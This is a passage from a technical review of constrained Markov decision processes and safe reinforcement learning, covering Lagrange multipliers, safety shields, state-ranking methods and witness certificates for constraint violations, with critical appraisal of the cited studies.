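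*Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* uses the term "scalarization fallacy" for the belief that one can solve a CMDP by fixing λ at its optimal value and maximising the penalised reward. It compares the problem to rock-paper-scissors. Against an opponent who picks each move with equal probability, every strategy has the same expected winnings, but a player who always chose rock would lose once the opponent adjusted. Similarly, "always short" does as well as any other policy while λ stays at 4, but not if λ can rise in response to the overspending.

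Many learning algorithms let λ adjust in this way. After each change to the policy, they update the multiplier by a small step η:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_C − d))

Suppose the robot's policy always switches to whichever route is worth more. When λ is below 4, the robot takes the short route and λ rises by 0.7η per update. When λ is above 4, it takes the long route and λ falls by 0.3η. The multiplier hovers around 4, and the rises and falls balance if the robot takes the short route in 30% of the updates. The average over training is right, but the policy at any given update is either always short or always long.

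*Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* simulates a similar problem with one state and two actions. When λ changes more slowly than the policy, λ settles at the right value but the policy keeps swinging between extremes. If the policy changes more slowly instead, it settles but λ does not. A designer who uses the final λ and policy from training could therefore have one that is reliable, but not both. Ding and colleagues designed two algorithms to stop the swings, and proved that the policies themselves, not just their average, approach an optimal one. One algorithm adds terms to the objective that discourage extreme policies and multipliers, which shifts the solution slightly.

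The multiplier can also jump between extremes. For a fixed policy, the penalty λ(J_C − d) is linear in λ, so the multiplier that maximizes it is the largest one allowed if the policy is over budget and zero if it is under. Yu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, classify this exact response in standard Lagrangian methods as "bang-bang" and propose a method that avoids it. A designer who wants to use λ to estimate how much reward a slightly looser budget would add should at least check that λ was stable at the end of training and that the policy's measured cost was close to the budget. Many cost critics underestimate cost, which also makes λ too low.

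### How many states need to randomise

With K budgets, some optimal policy uses at most K more actions than a policy that takes one action in each state. This follows from counting the positive variables in the linear program.

1. Add a variable to each budget constraint for the unspent part of that budget, so that the constraint becomes an equation.
2. A linear program of this kind that has a solution has one at a corner of the feasible region. At a corner, the positive variables have linearly independent columns of coefficients, so there are no more of them than there are equations in which they appear.
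3. If the policy visits m states, its positive variables appear in at most m + K equations, one for each visited state and one for each budget. The equations for unvisited states don't count, because no action the policy takes leads to those states.
4. Each visited state needs at least one action with a positive number of visits. This uses up m of the m + K positive variables and leaves at most K for extra actions.

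When the policy leaves part of a budget unused, one of these K variables represents the unused part, so the number of extra actions is at most the number of budgets that the policy uses in full. The robot problem has three states and one budget, and all four of its variables are positive: going short, going long, and the single actions in Corridor and Road.

The result is in Altman's 1999 book, and other work extends it. *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* proves that with K limits on long-run average costs, a policy never needs to randomise in more than K states. *Constrained discounted dynamic programming* (1996) proves the bound on extra actions for discounted problems with infinitely many states.

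### Whether the randomising state is where the constraint bites

One budget needs at most one randomising state, but that state may only partly show where the constraint binds. In a slightly larger example, deliveries begin at depot A or depot B with equal probability. At each depot, the short route costs 1 and the long route costs nothing. The short route earns 4 more than the long one at A, but only 2 more at B.

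| Budget | Short at A | Short at B | Cost from A | Cost from B | λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 80% | never | 0.4 | 0 | 4 |
| 0.5 | always | never | 0.5 | 0 | 2 to 4 |
| 0.7 | always | 40% | 0.5 | 0.2 | 2 |
| 1.2 | always | always | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

The best policy uses its budget at A first, because the same cost yields more reward there. With a budget of 0.7, it randomises only at B, although most of the cost comes from deliveries that begin at A. If the budget rose or fell slightly, the policy would incur more or less cost at the state where it randomises. This need not be the state where most of the cost arises, or where the constraint reduces reward the most. With a budget of 0.5, the constraint binds even though the policy doesn't randomise anywhere.

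The state where the policy randomises also depends on the budget and on how often deliveries begin at each depot. If 80% of deliveries began at A and the budget were 0.7, the policy would take the short route in 87.5% of deliveries from A and never from B. The randomisation would move from B to A, although the routes, rewards and costs at both depots would not change.

Sometimes the choice of state is arbitrary. If the short route earned 4 more at both depots and the budget were 0.4, the robot could randomise at A and always take the long route from B, do the reverse, or take the short route 40% of the time from both. All of these policies are optimal, so the designer sees whichever one the solver returns.

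A policy that remembers its past may not need to randomise at all. In the small damage problem from the first section, the policy that counts its moves does as well on average as the one that chooses at random. *Constrained discounted dynamic programming* makes the related point that an optimal policy that depends only on the state may randomise infinitely often in one run, but other optimal policies randomise no more times per run than there are constraints.

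If designers rule out randomisation, the Lagrange multiplier no longer gives a simple rate at which reward rises with the budget. A robot that must always take the same route gets a reward of 6 for any budget below 1 and 10 for any budget of 1 or more. A small increase in budget therefore usually adds nothing, but an increase that takes the budget to 1 adds 4. Computation also becomes harder. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* gives a proof that checking whether any non-random policy meets the constraints is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm can do it efficiently for every large problem.

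### A multiplier for each state

A constraint on every state gives more information about location. Ma, Guan and colleagues (2021), in *Feasible Actor-Critic*, require the cost-to-go V_C(s) to stay within d from every possible starting state where some policy can achieve this. Each state then has its own multiplier λ(s), and the policy maximises

E_s[ V_R(s) − λ(s)(V_C(s) − d) ]

where V_R(s) is the expected reward from s onwards. A neural network learns λ(s) alongside the policy. If the estimated cost-to-go is above d, training pushes the multiplier up, and if it is below d, training pushes it down. Ma and colleagues interpret the result as follows, with the robot's states as an illustration in which a run may begin anywhere and the limit is 0.3.

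| λ(s) | Meaning | In the robot example |
|---|---|---|
| zero | the limit does not restrict the policy here | Road |
| positive and finite | the best policy is exactly at the limit | Start |
| infinite | no policy can meet the limit from here | Corridor |

The multiplier for Corridor grows without bound because the cost from there is 1 under any policy. This map is more informative than the single λ of 4 because it distinguishes the state where the robot still has a useful choice from the one where it is too late to avoid the cost.

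A trained network can't output infinity, so Ma and colleagues treat any value above a threshold as infinite. For their navigation tasks, they set the threshold to 2 using what they call a heuristic, based on the ratio between the average gradients of the reward and cost estimates.

Ma and colleagues give little evidence that the map is right. They picked one episode from each of two navigation tasks and showed three moments from each. In one episode, the multiplier was above the threshold while moving blocks obstructed the agent, fell to a finite value as the agent steered around fixed obstacles, and reached zero when the way to the goal was clear. These readings are plausible, but they did not check independently that no policy could have met the limit at the first moment. They calculated the true feasible region for a simple braking task, but compared it with the region that an ordinary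 expected-cost method achieved, not with the multiplier network's output. They report no accuracy figure for the multipliers on any task.

The policies exceeded the limit on dangerous actions in 3 of 100 test episodes on one task and 8 of 100 on the other, compared with between 47 and 77 for the three standard algorithms, but they earned less reward. This is evidence that the multipliers helped to keep the agent safe, but a network can do that even if its boundary is in the wrong place.

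Ma and colleagues give a good argument that the multipliers might add information to a cost critic's estimates. An estimate above the limit d can mean that no policy could meet the constraint from that state, or only that the current policy handles the state badly. At two of the six moments they showed, the estimated cost was over the limit, but the multiplier was above its threshold at only one of them. They conclude that a better policy could have made the other state safe.

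However, the size of a learned multiplier also depends on how often training sampled the state and how long the policy handled it badly. A state from which the constraint can be satisfied can build up a large multiplier before the policy learns to satisfy it. If the agent rarely visited a state, its multiplier may still be small even when no policy could satisfy the constraint from there.

*Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control (SRMPC)* (2025) uses the same interpretation for motion planning in self-driving cars, again treating multipliers above a chosen threshold as infinite. *EigenSafe* (2025) presents a method for estimating how likely an agent is to stay safe. In theory its multiplier should depend on both state and action, but in its experiments a single number that grew during training was enough to enforce the constraints. A designer who only needs a safe policy may therefore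 not need a multiplier for each state, but a single number can't show her where the constraints bind.

### Explaining a trade-off to users

A multiplier is also hard to interpret for someone who doesn't know the alternatives. *Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning* (Sukkerd, Simmons and Garlan, 2020) explains a robot's plan by comparing it with plans the robot could have chosen instead. The robot crosses a building and tries to keep down its travel time, expected number of collisions and intrusion into private areas. It minimises a weighted sum of the three, so the original problem has no budget.

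To find an alternative for each of the three concerns, the method adds a constraint that limits the concern to somewhat below its value under the current plan, then solves the problem again. It then fills in a template that states what the alternative would improve, what it would make worse, and that the robot judged the exchange not worthwhile. In one example, the robot rejects a route that is 5 minutes shorter because it would add 0.4 expected collisions, which implies that the robot counts a collision as at least as bad as 12.5 minutes of delay. For the delivery robot in this report's example, the explanation would be that always going long reduces the expected cost by 0.3 but loses 1.2 in reward, which is again a rate of 4 units of reward per unit of cost.

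The alternative plans never randomise. Sukkerd and colleagues argue that such plans are easier to describe and better suited to a task the robot carries out only once. They add yes-or-no variables to the linear program so that each state has only one action. They also treat the limit as a target that the alternative may miss slightly, because an alternative almost identical to the current plan would not help the user understand the trade-off.

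They tested the explanations with 106 people recruited online, of whom 99 gave valid answers. Each participant received a list of prices, such as $1 per second of travel, and judged whether each of three plans was the best available at those prices. In half of the scenarios the plan was the best, and in the others the robot had planned with different weights. The 49 people in the control group saw only the plan and its expected time, collisions and intrusiveness. The 50 in the treatment group also saw one to three alternatives with explanations.

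The odds of a correct answer were 3.8 times higher with explanations (95% confidence interval 2.03 to 7.12). The paper also says participants were 3.8 times more likely to be correct, which overstates the effect because odds are not probabilities. Under the fitted model, explanations raised a typical participant's chance of answering a typical question correctly from about 68% to 89% when the plan suited the participant's prices, and from about 44% to 75% when it did not. Participants' confidence rose by 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 4.

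The effect is large, and it is largest when the robot has the wrong priorities, which is when users most need help. But the alternatives also gave participants much of what they needed for the task, since they could work out a total for each one and compare them. The study therefore doesn't separate the benefit of the explanation from the benefit of seeing other options. The explanations also compare whole plans, so they show the robot's priorities but not the states where the collisions happen.

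### Showing reward and cost values side by side

Reward decomposition makes a similar comparison for a single action. If the total reward is a weighted sum of several parts, the value of an action is the same weighted sum of the values of the parts:

Q(s,a) = Σ_i w_i Q_i(s,a)

The Lagrangian value Q_R − λQ_C is a weighted sum of two parts, with weights 1 and −λ. A designer can show the parts as side-by-side bars instead of showing only the total. At Start, going short would have bars of +10 for reward and −4 for cost, and going long would have bars of +6 and 0.

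Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, tested such bars on 124 people who were not AI experts. They watched an agent play a simple strategy game that gave or took away points for damaging or destroying forts and towns. One group saw the bars, one saw maps of the parts of the screen that most affected the agent's estimates, one saw both, and one saw neither. Participants then described how the agent made its decisions. Only the group that saw both did significantly better than the group that saw neither, although people who saw bars, with or without maps, did better on average than people who did not.

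More information did not always help participants predict the agent's next move. In three of the 14 situations, the group with both explanations did worst and the group with neither did best. Some participants said there was too much to take in.

The bars also showed that the agent wrongly predicted large penalties for damaging its own side when it attacked enemies. It made this error because it had sometimes attacked friendly units at random during training. All eight participants who noticed the error had seen the bars. The total value would have hidden it, since the agent still chose sensible actions.

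A part can have a long bar without influencing the decision. If every route from Start had an extra unavoidable cost of 5, the cost bars would be much longer, but the choice between the routes would not change. In *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues (2022) measure a part's influence by how much leaving it out changes the direction in which training would adjust the action. For a cost with multiplier λ, this influence is proportional to λ times the slope of Q_C with respect to the action, so it is zero when the action makes no difference to the cost.

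In one experiment by MacGlashan and colleagues, a simulated two-legged robot learned to stand still instead of walking. The penalty for falling had the most influence early in training, which suggested that it was discouraging the robot from trying to walk. When they started the penalty at a hundredth of its normal weight and raised it gradually, the robot made significantly more forward progress. This is stronger evidence than the influence measurements alone, because they changed the suspected cause and the behaviour changed as predicted.

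They also point out that the values describe only the current policy. If λ doubled, a designer could recalculate the bars at once, but the new bars would not show what the policy would do after retraining. The bars also show the agent's own estimates, which may be wrong, as they were in the strategy game.

### Multipliers in routing and scheduling

*Constraint-Anchored Attribution* (Afifi, 2026) combines multipliers with a neural network's sensitivity to its inputs. It covers combinatorial optimisation, where a network builds a route or schedule one step at a time. The constraints are hard rules, such as a vehicle's capacity, rather than CMDP budgets on expected cost. The aim is to identify which kind of constraint best accounts for a choice, for example whether a van went to a certain customer next because of its remaining capacity, a delivery window or the distance.

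For each kind of constraint k, the score for choosing action a is

Λ_k = λ_k · Σ_j | x_j · ∂ log π(a|s)/∂x_j |

where the sum covers the inputs x_j that belong to that constraint, such as the customers' delivery windows. The sum measures how sensitive the network's choice is to those inputs. The multiplier λ_k comes from a simplified version of the routing problem that allows fractional solutions, so that it becomes a linear program. Without the multipliers, a constraint with many input numbers can get a high score even when it does not restrict the solution.

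To test the scores, Afifi searched for a small change to the inputs that would alter the network's choice but keep the problem valid, then noted which kind of constraint the change affected. The table gives the share of cases in which the highest score pointed to the same kind.

| Problem | Cases | With multipliers | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle routing with capacities and delivery windows | 344 | 96.5% | 75.0% |
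| Collecting prizes on a route of limited length | 281 | 77.2% | 35.2% |
| Assigning jobs to machines | 59 | 100% | 100% |

Afifi had predicted the tie in the last problem, because there the constraint with the highest multiplier also had the most input sensitivity.

The gains on the two routing problems are large, but the test favours the method in some ways. In the reference, each problem had the same leading kind of constraint in every setting Afifi tried, such as distance in vehicle routing, so an explanation that always named that kind might also score well. Afifi did not include this comparison. The multipliers within one kind of constraint can also be combined in several ways, and in the prize problem, averaging them gave completely different answers from adding them. Afifi chose averaging partly because it agreed with the reference. When the multipliers came from a different approximate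 solver, agreement fell to 0% on all three problems.

The multipliers also describe the problem rather than the network. They measure how much a constraint limits the best solution to the simplified problem, whereas the networks' solutions were between 7% and 11% worse than those of classical solvers. A constraint can have a large multiplier in the linear program but little effect on the network's choice. Only the sensitivity term in the score depends on the network.

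## Finding the states where the choice of action matters most for safety

A multiplier measures how strongly a budget limits the reward, but a designer who wants to prevent violations also needs to know which states to examine. She can mark the states where some action is too risky, or rank states by how much the outcome changes when she replaces the policy's action. She can also look for a small part of the model that is enough to prove the limit is broken. These methods need different inputs and can identify different states in the same problem.

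### Risk under the safest continuation

A shield is a program that blocks an agent's riskiest actions. It is usually a large table of the actions allowed in each state, so an operator can see that it blocked an action but not why. *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) explains such tables with small decision trees. The method needs a model of the environment with known transition probabilities, a definition of a violation, a number of steps h to look ahead and a risk threshold ε.

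The risk of a state is the lowest probability of a violation that any policy could achieve from there. The risk of an action is the average risk of the states it leads to:

risk(s, h) = min_π P(violation within h steps from s under π)

risk(s, a, h) = Σ_{s′} P(s′|s,a) risk(s′, h − 1)

If a violation has cost 1 and ends the run, an action's risk is its cost-to-go under the safest possible policy. An action is safe if its risk is at most ε, and each state then falls into one of four classes.

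| Class | Condition | What the shield allows |
|---|---|---|
| safe | every action is safe | every action |
| critical | some actions are safe and others are not | the safe actions |
| dangerous | no action is safe, but no violation has happened yet | only the action with the lowest risk |
| unsafe | a violation has happened | nothing |

In the robot example, suppose a violation means incurring the corridor's cost and ε is 0.3. Going short has a risk of 1 and going long has a risk of 0, so Start is critical. Corridor is dangerous because its only action is certain to incur the cost, and Road is safe. The multipliers for individual states in the previous section separated Start from Corridor in the same way, but a neural network had to learn them, whereas the designer calculates these classes directly from the model.

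The explanation has three levels. At level 1, a decision tree uses yes-or-no tests to classify every state in the model correctly. At level 2, each critical or dangerous leaf of that tree has its own tree, which gives the allowed actions. If the operator asks why the shield blocked an action, the method builds a level 3 tree of possible futures. The method forces the blocked action once, follows it with the lowest-risk actions, and collects the most probable runs that end in a violation until their total probability exceeds ε.

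In one of Rieder and colleagues' examples, a vehicle is at position 3 and an obstacle is at position 7. The state is critical because the distance is between 3 and 10 metres, and only braking is allowed because the distance is under 5 metres. The level 3 tree shows that keeping the same speed would take the vehicle to position 5, where even braking would lead to a collision within two steps.

Rieder and colleagues compared the number of nodes in the trees with the number of entries in the shield's table. These are their results for highway driving and for steering an aircraft along a taxiway.

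| Task | Shield's table | Whole shield as one tree | Level 1 tree | Level 2 tree, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two lanes, fixed speed | 358 | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| Two lanes, variable speed | 3,553 | 113 | 9 | 33 |
| Three lanes, fixed speed | 8,355 | 18 | 17 | 2.5 |
| Three lanes, variable speed | 232,216 | 555 | 57 | 45.1 |
| Taxiing, first version | 1,105 | 39 | 21 | 6 |
| Taxiing, second version | 1,107 | 37 | 33 | 5 |

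Most of the reduction in size comes from replacing the table with a tree. On the largest task, a single tree is about 400 times smaller than the table, and the level 1 tree is about ten times smaller than the single tree. Individual trees can also be much larger than the average. In the two-lane task with variable speed, one level 2 tree has 81 nodes while the others are small.

The trees are small partly because the designer can supply questions for them to use. One question in the highway task concerns the distance that would be left before the car broke the safety limit if it accelerated. Answering it involves some of the shield's calculation, which is not counted in the size of the tree. Rieder and colleagues acknowledge that a question about certain special cases would drastically shrink the tree for the largest task, but that writing one takes more detailed knowledge of the domain.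 They also tested the method on a simulated frozen lake with holes. The trees stayed small when holes covered about 4% of the lake but grew when they covered 20%, because critical states became harder to distinguish from dangerous ones. They did not test whether operators understand the explanations, and leave a user study to future work.

The label "safe" also applies to only one decision at a time. On the frozen lake, the threshold was 0.075, so an action with a risk of 0.05 would count as safe. If an agent takes ten such actions, each from a state where it could have avoided the risk altogether, its chance of falling in is about 40%. The risk of each action is calculated on the assumption that the agent will behave as safely as possible afterwards, but the shield does not require it to.

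### Risk under the agent's own policy

Shefin, Le and colleagues (2025), in *xSRL*, compute risk under the policy that the agent actually follows. Their method needs recorded runs with rewards and costs, but no model of the environment. After the policy is fixed, they train one critic to estimate its future reward and another to estimate its future cost, Q_C. A state is safety-critical if the policy chooses at least one action there with

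Q_C(s,a) > ε

With the same threshold of 0.3, this definition marks both Start and Corridor for the robot's best feasible policy, because going short and the only action in Corridor both have a Q_C of 1. The result changes if the robot always goes long.

| State | Class under the safest continuation | xSRL, best feasible policy | xSRL, always long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | critical | safety-critical | not marked |
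| Corridor | dangerous | safety-critical | safety-critical, but never visited |
| Road | safe | not marked | not marked |

Rieder and colleagues classify states by properties of the environment, so Start is critical because a risky action is available there, even if the robot never takes it. xSRL's marks depend on the policy and change when the robot learns to behave differently. However, they don't distinguish a state where the robot could still avoid the cost from one where it is too late, because they don't account for what a safer policy could do.

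The two can also trace the risk to different decisions, as the two baselines did in the earlier example of a robot that chooses a load and then a speed. Assuming the safest continuation is like using the careful baseline, so choosing the heavy load carries no risk, and only driving fast afterwards does. For the careless policy, xSRL also marks the choice of load. A designer who plans to retrain the whole policy may prefer the first map, while one who has to work with the existing driver needs the second, which shows that heavy loads are dangerous with that driver.

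Looking only one step ahead requires less information, because an engineer can label the forbidden actions without knowing all the transition probabilities. *SAFEADAPT* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) calls a state safety-critical if any available action could lead to an unsafe state in the next step, and uses this definition to preserve safe behaviour when an agent learns a new task. In the robot example, however, the definition marks Corridor but misses Start, where the robot makes its only decision.

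Shefin and colleagues present the risks as a graph, using their earlier method, CAPS. CAPS groups similar states from up to 500 recorded steps into clusters and draws arrows for the actions that lead from one cluster to another. xSRL adds the average expected reward and cost of each cluster. If a separate safety policy sometimes overrides the agent, xSRL also labels each arrow with the policy that made most of the decisions there. The averages can hide a dangerous state. If one state in a cluster of ten has an expected cost of 1 and the others have none, the cluster's average is 0.1, well below the threshold of 0.3.

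Shefin and colleagues tested the graphs in five cases on a simulated navigation task. Two cases used one agent, with and without an attack that forced it to take harmful actions, and the other three used agents with added safety methods. The graphs correctly predicted the agent's action in 32% to 63% of steps, and the normalised error in their risk estimates was between 33% and 63%. The paper's introduction gives an error below 33.5%, but only one of the five cases met that figure. A designer could use such a graph to find regions worth investigating, but shouldn't rely on it to predict individual actions.

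Shefin and colleagues also used the graphs to choose where to attack. Forcing harmful actions in half of the states marked as high-risk reduced the original agent's safety by about 72%, while agents with added safety methods were less affected. This shows that mistakes in the marked states can be serious. It is weaker evidence that the graphs identify the right states, because the reported results compare different agents attacked in the same states and don't compare attacks on marked and unmarked states.

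In the user study, 270 participants saw the estimated risks and rewards at particular moments, the plain CAPS graph, or the xSRL graph, which combines the two. They predicted what an agent would do in a high-risk state, why it would do that, and whether it would reach its goal safely.

| Explanation | Correct, agents without added safety | Correct, agents with added safety |
|---|---|---|
| Estimates at particular moments | 48.1% | 68.9% |
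| Plain graph | 60.4% | 73.7% |
| xSRL | 60.4% | 77.4% |

The results mainly support the graph, although Shefin and colleagues conclude that the combination works best. xSRL tied with the plain graph for agents without added safety. For the other agents, participants gave ten more correct answers out of 270 with xSRL, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When participants also had to pick the safer of two agents, they did slightly better on average with the plain graph (84%) than with xSRL (81%). The added risk estimates may still help a developer decide where to intervene, but these questions did not test that.

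### Replacing the policy's action with a default

A state can be risky even if the policy's choice of action there makes little difference. *Ranking Policy Decisions* (Pouget, Chockler and colleagues, 2020) ranks states by how much the outcome depends on using the policy's action instead of a simple default, such as repeating the previous action. The method requires a simulator, a default action and a test that each run passes or fails, but no knowledge of how the policy works.

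1. Run the policy. When it reaches a state for the first time in that run, replace its action with the default with a fixed probability, which was 0.2 in most of the experiments. Keep the same choice if the run returns to that state.
2. Record whether the run passes the test.
3. After many runs, count how often each state appeared in passing and failing runs, with the policy's action and with the default.
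4. Give a high rank to states where the policy's action tends to go with passing and the default with failing.

The scoring formulas come from software testing, where they help programmers find the line of code most likely to contain a bug. For a self-driving car, Pouget and colleagues suggest using "was there a crash?" as the test and driving straight ahead as the default. The ranking would then show which of the policy's decisions most affected whether the car crashed, compared with driving straight ahead.

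McNamee and Chockler (2021), in *Causal policy ranking*, replace one decision at a time and measure its causal effect directly:

C(s,a) = V_{π,a}(s_0) − E_{a′}[ V_{π,a′}(s_0) ]

V_{π,a}(s_0) is the expected reward from the start of the run if the agent takes action a at the chosen step and otherwise follows its policy. The second term is the average of this value over random actions a′ at that step. If reward is replaced with cost, the effect resembles the cost advantage from an earlier section, but it compares the action with a random one instead of with the average over the policy's own choices.

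The default can determine whether a decision looks harmful or protective. The table compares the robot's best feasible policy, which has an expected cost of 0.3, with three defaults at Start.

| Default at Start | Expected cost with the default | Change from using the policy instead |
|---|---|---|
| always long | 0 | +0.3 |
| always short | 1 | −0.7 |
| either route with equal chance | 0.5 | −0.2 |

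The policy's decision adds to the cost compared with always going long, but reduces it compared with either of the other defaults. If the policy always goes long, replacing its decision with a default of going long has no effect, and Start falls to the bottom of the ranking.

Pouget and colleagues give a similar example from CartPole, where the agent balances a pole by moving a cart left or right. If the default is to move right, states in which the pole leans left become more important, because moving right would make it fall. States in which it leans right become less important, because moving right would help balance it. A default of repeating the previous action doesn't favor either side.

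Replacing one decision at a time can also miss safeguards when any one of them is enough to prevent a cost. The careful policy in the load example takes the light load and drives slowly. If the defaults are the heavy load and fast driving, replacing either decision alone adds no cost, so neither seems to matter. Replacing both adds a cost of 1. Pouget and colleagues' method can detect such combinations because it replaces several decisions in the same run, although it may need many runs to separate their effects. McNamee and Chockler suggest that more sophisticated causal methods could also account for such combinations.

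Calculating the exact importance of every decision is infeasible except in very simple problems, so Pouget and colleagues tested their rankings by pruning the policies. They kept the policy's action in the highest-ranked states and used a default everywhere else, which was to repeat the previous action. If the ranking is good, the pruned policy should still perform well. The table gives the smallest share of states they had to keep to recover 90% of the original performance, and the share of steps in which the pruned policy still used the original action.

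| Task | States kept | States kept with a random ranking | Steps using the original action |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 31% | 65% | 22% |
| MiniGrid, a maze-like grid | 49% | 99% | 76% |
| Pong | 21% | 79% | 42% |
| Breakout | 10% | 100% | 54% |
| StarGunner | 40% | 100% | 99% |

The rankings are informative, since random ones did much worse. But the states ranked as less important may also be ones the policy rarely visits, as in StarGunner, where the pruned policy behaved almost the same as the original. In nine of the 23 Atari games, the pruned policy still took the original action in more than 90% of steps, and in six others it never recovered 90% of the original performance. In Boxing, 75% of the states the pruned policy visited had not appeared when Pouget and colleagues computed the ranking, so the policy mostly took default actions. They also ranked states by how often the policy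 visits them. This ranking did well when measured by the number of states that kept the original action, but much worse when measured by the number of steps, because it keeps the original action in the most visited states.

They then repeated the tests with a random action as the default and concluded that the choice of default did not affect their overall findings, although it did matter on some tasks. The share of steps that needed the original action rose from 42% to 96% in Pong and from 22% to 61% in CartPole, but fell from 97% to 71% in Phoenix. These figures reflect how well the pruned policies performed, not whether both defaults ranked the same states highest. The ranking matters most for tracing a violation, and it could change even when the results are stable.

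McNamee and Chockler ran the pruning test on 20 MiniGrid tasks in which the agent had to reach a goal without falling into lava. Their causal ranking did about as well as the earlier method. They argue that the causal ranking is still preferable because it is more direct and easier to interpret.

Both sets of tests measured reward. Avoiding lava and keeping the pole upright are partly safety tasks, but the tests don't show whether the rankings would find the decisions that push a policy over a separate cost budget. A policy may also handle an important state well. Pouget and colleagues compared a good CartPole policy with a poor one and found that they chose the same action 80% of the time in the top tenth of states, compared with about 64% overall. The poor policy handled most of the important states correctly and made its mistakes mainly in lower-ranked states.

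### A small part of the model that proves the violation

The level 3 tree described above proves that an action is too risky by listing runs until their total probability passes the threshold. These lists can become very long. Funke, Jantsch and Baier (2019), in *Farkas certificates and minimal witnesses for probabilistic reachability constraints*, look for a set of states instead. They keep part of the model and redirect every transition out of that part to a harmless end state. This cannot raise the probability of a violation, so if the probability is still over the threshold, it must be over the threshold in the full model too. The part they keep is then called a witnessing subsystem, or witness.

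Suppose the robot takes the short route with probability 0.4 and the limit on the probability of incurring the cost is 0.3. Start and Corridor together are a witness, because without Road the robot still reaches the corridor with probability 0.4, which is enough to prove the violation. Both states are needed, since a witness must include a path from the start of the run to the cost.

The method needs a complete model with a finite number of states. When the policy is fixed, a designer can prove that the probability of a violation is at least λ by finding a number z(s) ≥ 0 for each state such that

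z(s) ≤ P(violation next | s) + Σ_{s′} P(s′|s) z(s′) for every state s

z(s_0) ≥ λ

The sum covers the states from which the run can continue. Each z(s) is a lower bound on the probability of a violation from s, because repeatedly replacing each z(s′) on the right with its own upper limit until the runs end leaves only the probabilities of actual violations. For the robot, z(Start) = 0.4, z(Corridor) = 1 and z(Road) = 0 satisfy the conditions with λ = 0.4. Anyone can check these numbers by arithmetic, without trusting the program that found them.

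Funke and colleagues call such a set of numbers a Farkas certificate, after Farkas' lemma, which states that a system of linear inequalities has no solution exactly when a certain related system has one. The lemma makes it possible to certify either that a limit holds or that it is broken. The states with positive numbers form a witness, because the inequalities still hold when the designer deletes all other states. Conversely, every witness gives a certificate that is zero outside it, so a small witness corresponds to a solution with many zeros.

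If the policy is not fixed, the designer has to decide what she wants to prove. Numbers that satisfy the inequality for every available action prove that every policy breaks the limit. To prove that at least one policy does, the certificate instead has a number y(s,a) for each state and action, with

Σ_a y(s,a) ≤ μ(s) + Σ_{s′,a′} y(s′,a′) P(s|s′,a′) for every state s

Σ_{s,a} y(s,a) P(violation next | s,a) ≥ λ

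These are almost the same as the constraints on visits in the previous section's linear program, but without discounting. The first line has ≤ instead of = because a proof can leave out some visits. In the robot example, one policy (always going short) breaks the limit and another (always going long) respects it, but the designer learns nothing from either fact about the policy her robot has learned. To get a witness for that policy, she has to fix its probabilities first.

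### Why a smallest witness is hard to find and may not be unique

A standard solver can find a certificate quickly, but finding the smallest witness is much harder. Funke and colleagues prove that deciding whether a witness with at most k states exists is NP-complete, even when the policy is fixed and no run visits a state twice. No efficient general algorithm is known for this problem, as with the search for a non-random policy in the previous section.

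The proof turns a known hard problem, finding a group of points in a network that are all connected to each other, into a search for a witness. It builds a model with one state for each point and one for each connection, and each point's state leads to the states for its connections. A small set of states can carry enough probability only if the chosen points share as many connections as possible, so finding such a set also solves the original problem. Choosing states one by one doesn't always work because the value of keeping one state depends on which others are kept. An efficient method exists if the model is a tree, where there is only one way to reach each state. The method works backwards from the ends and records the highest probability that each branch can contribute for each number of states.

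An exact method adds a yes-or-no variable for each state to the linear program and minimises the number of states kept. When Funke and colleagues tested it on models of two communication protocols, it reached the 30-minute time limit in almost every case. Their faster approximation solves the linear program, increases the weight on small positive values in the objective, and solves it again so that many of those values fall to zero. The second solution was usually smaller, but more rounds did not help much. Sometimes the approximation found a smaller witness when they raised λ. A witness for a higher λ is also valid for a lower one, so in those cases the witness found for the lower λ was not the smallest possible.

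There may also be several smallest witnesses. Suppose a delivery has a 0.2 chance of a collision in each of three places, and the limit on the sum of these chances is 0.3. Any two of the places are enough to prove that the policy breaks the limit, since together they contribute 0.4, but each pair leaves out a place that is just as dangerous. In general, the certificates form a region with many corners, and different corners can have the same number of zeros. The solver returns one of these corners, and which one it returns may depend on details of the solver that have nothing to do with safety.

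A state left out of a witness can therefore still be partly responsible for the violation. Repairing every state in a witness may not remove the violation either. If the limit is 0.1, any one of the three places is a witness, but making that place safe would still leave a collision probability of 0.4. The split by visits in an earlier section would give each place a share of 0.2, so it better shows how much each one contributes. A witness is more useful as a short, checkable proof of the violation that includes the routes leading to it.

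### Witnesses for several requirements

A robot that avoids every violation by never moving doesn't do its task, so a designer may want to check the task and safety together. *Certificates and Witnesses for Multi-Objective Queries in Markov Decision Processes* (Baier, Chau and Klüppelholz, 2024) extended the certificates to several requirements at once. One example is checking whether a policy can reach a goal with probability at least 0.9 while keeping the probability of an error at or below 0.2. This is close to a CMDP, although the limits apply to probabilities instead of expected totals. The paper also covers long-run averages.

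The certificate proves that no policy can meet all the requirements by assigning each one a weight. Suppose the designer wants the robot to take the short route in at least 50% of deliveries and avoid the corridor in at least 70%. With a weight of 1 on each requirement, the required probabilities add up to 1.2, but the actual probabilities add up to 1 under any policy, so no policy can satisfy both. The weights play a similar role to the Lagrange multiplier.

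*Certificates and Witnesses for Multi-objective ω-regular Queries in Markov Decision Processes* (Baier, Chau and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to requirements about the order of events in runs that never end, such as a server answering every request. Designers can also choose what to minimise. For example, they can give the same label to all the states in one component of a system and look for the witness with the fewest components, which may be easier to act on than one with the fewest states.

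Requirements about the order of events can make even small models difficult, because the method has to add memory of what has already happened. One test, on a protocol with 128 states, required that the system eventually become stable and that it was in a particular condition exactly k steps earlier. For the 12 values of k from 3 to 14, the general method found a smallest witness within ten minutes in three cases, while a newer method that works only when the policy is fixed did so in nine. A policy that takes camera images as input has far too many states for either method, so the designer would first have to build a simplified model, and the witness would prove something only about that model.

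## Assigning blame within a single run

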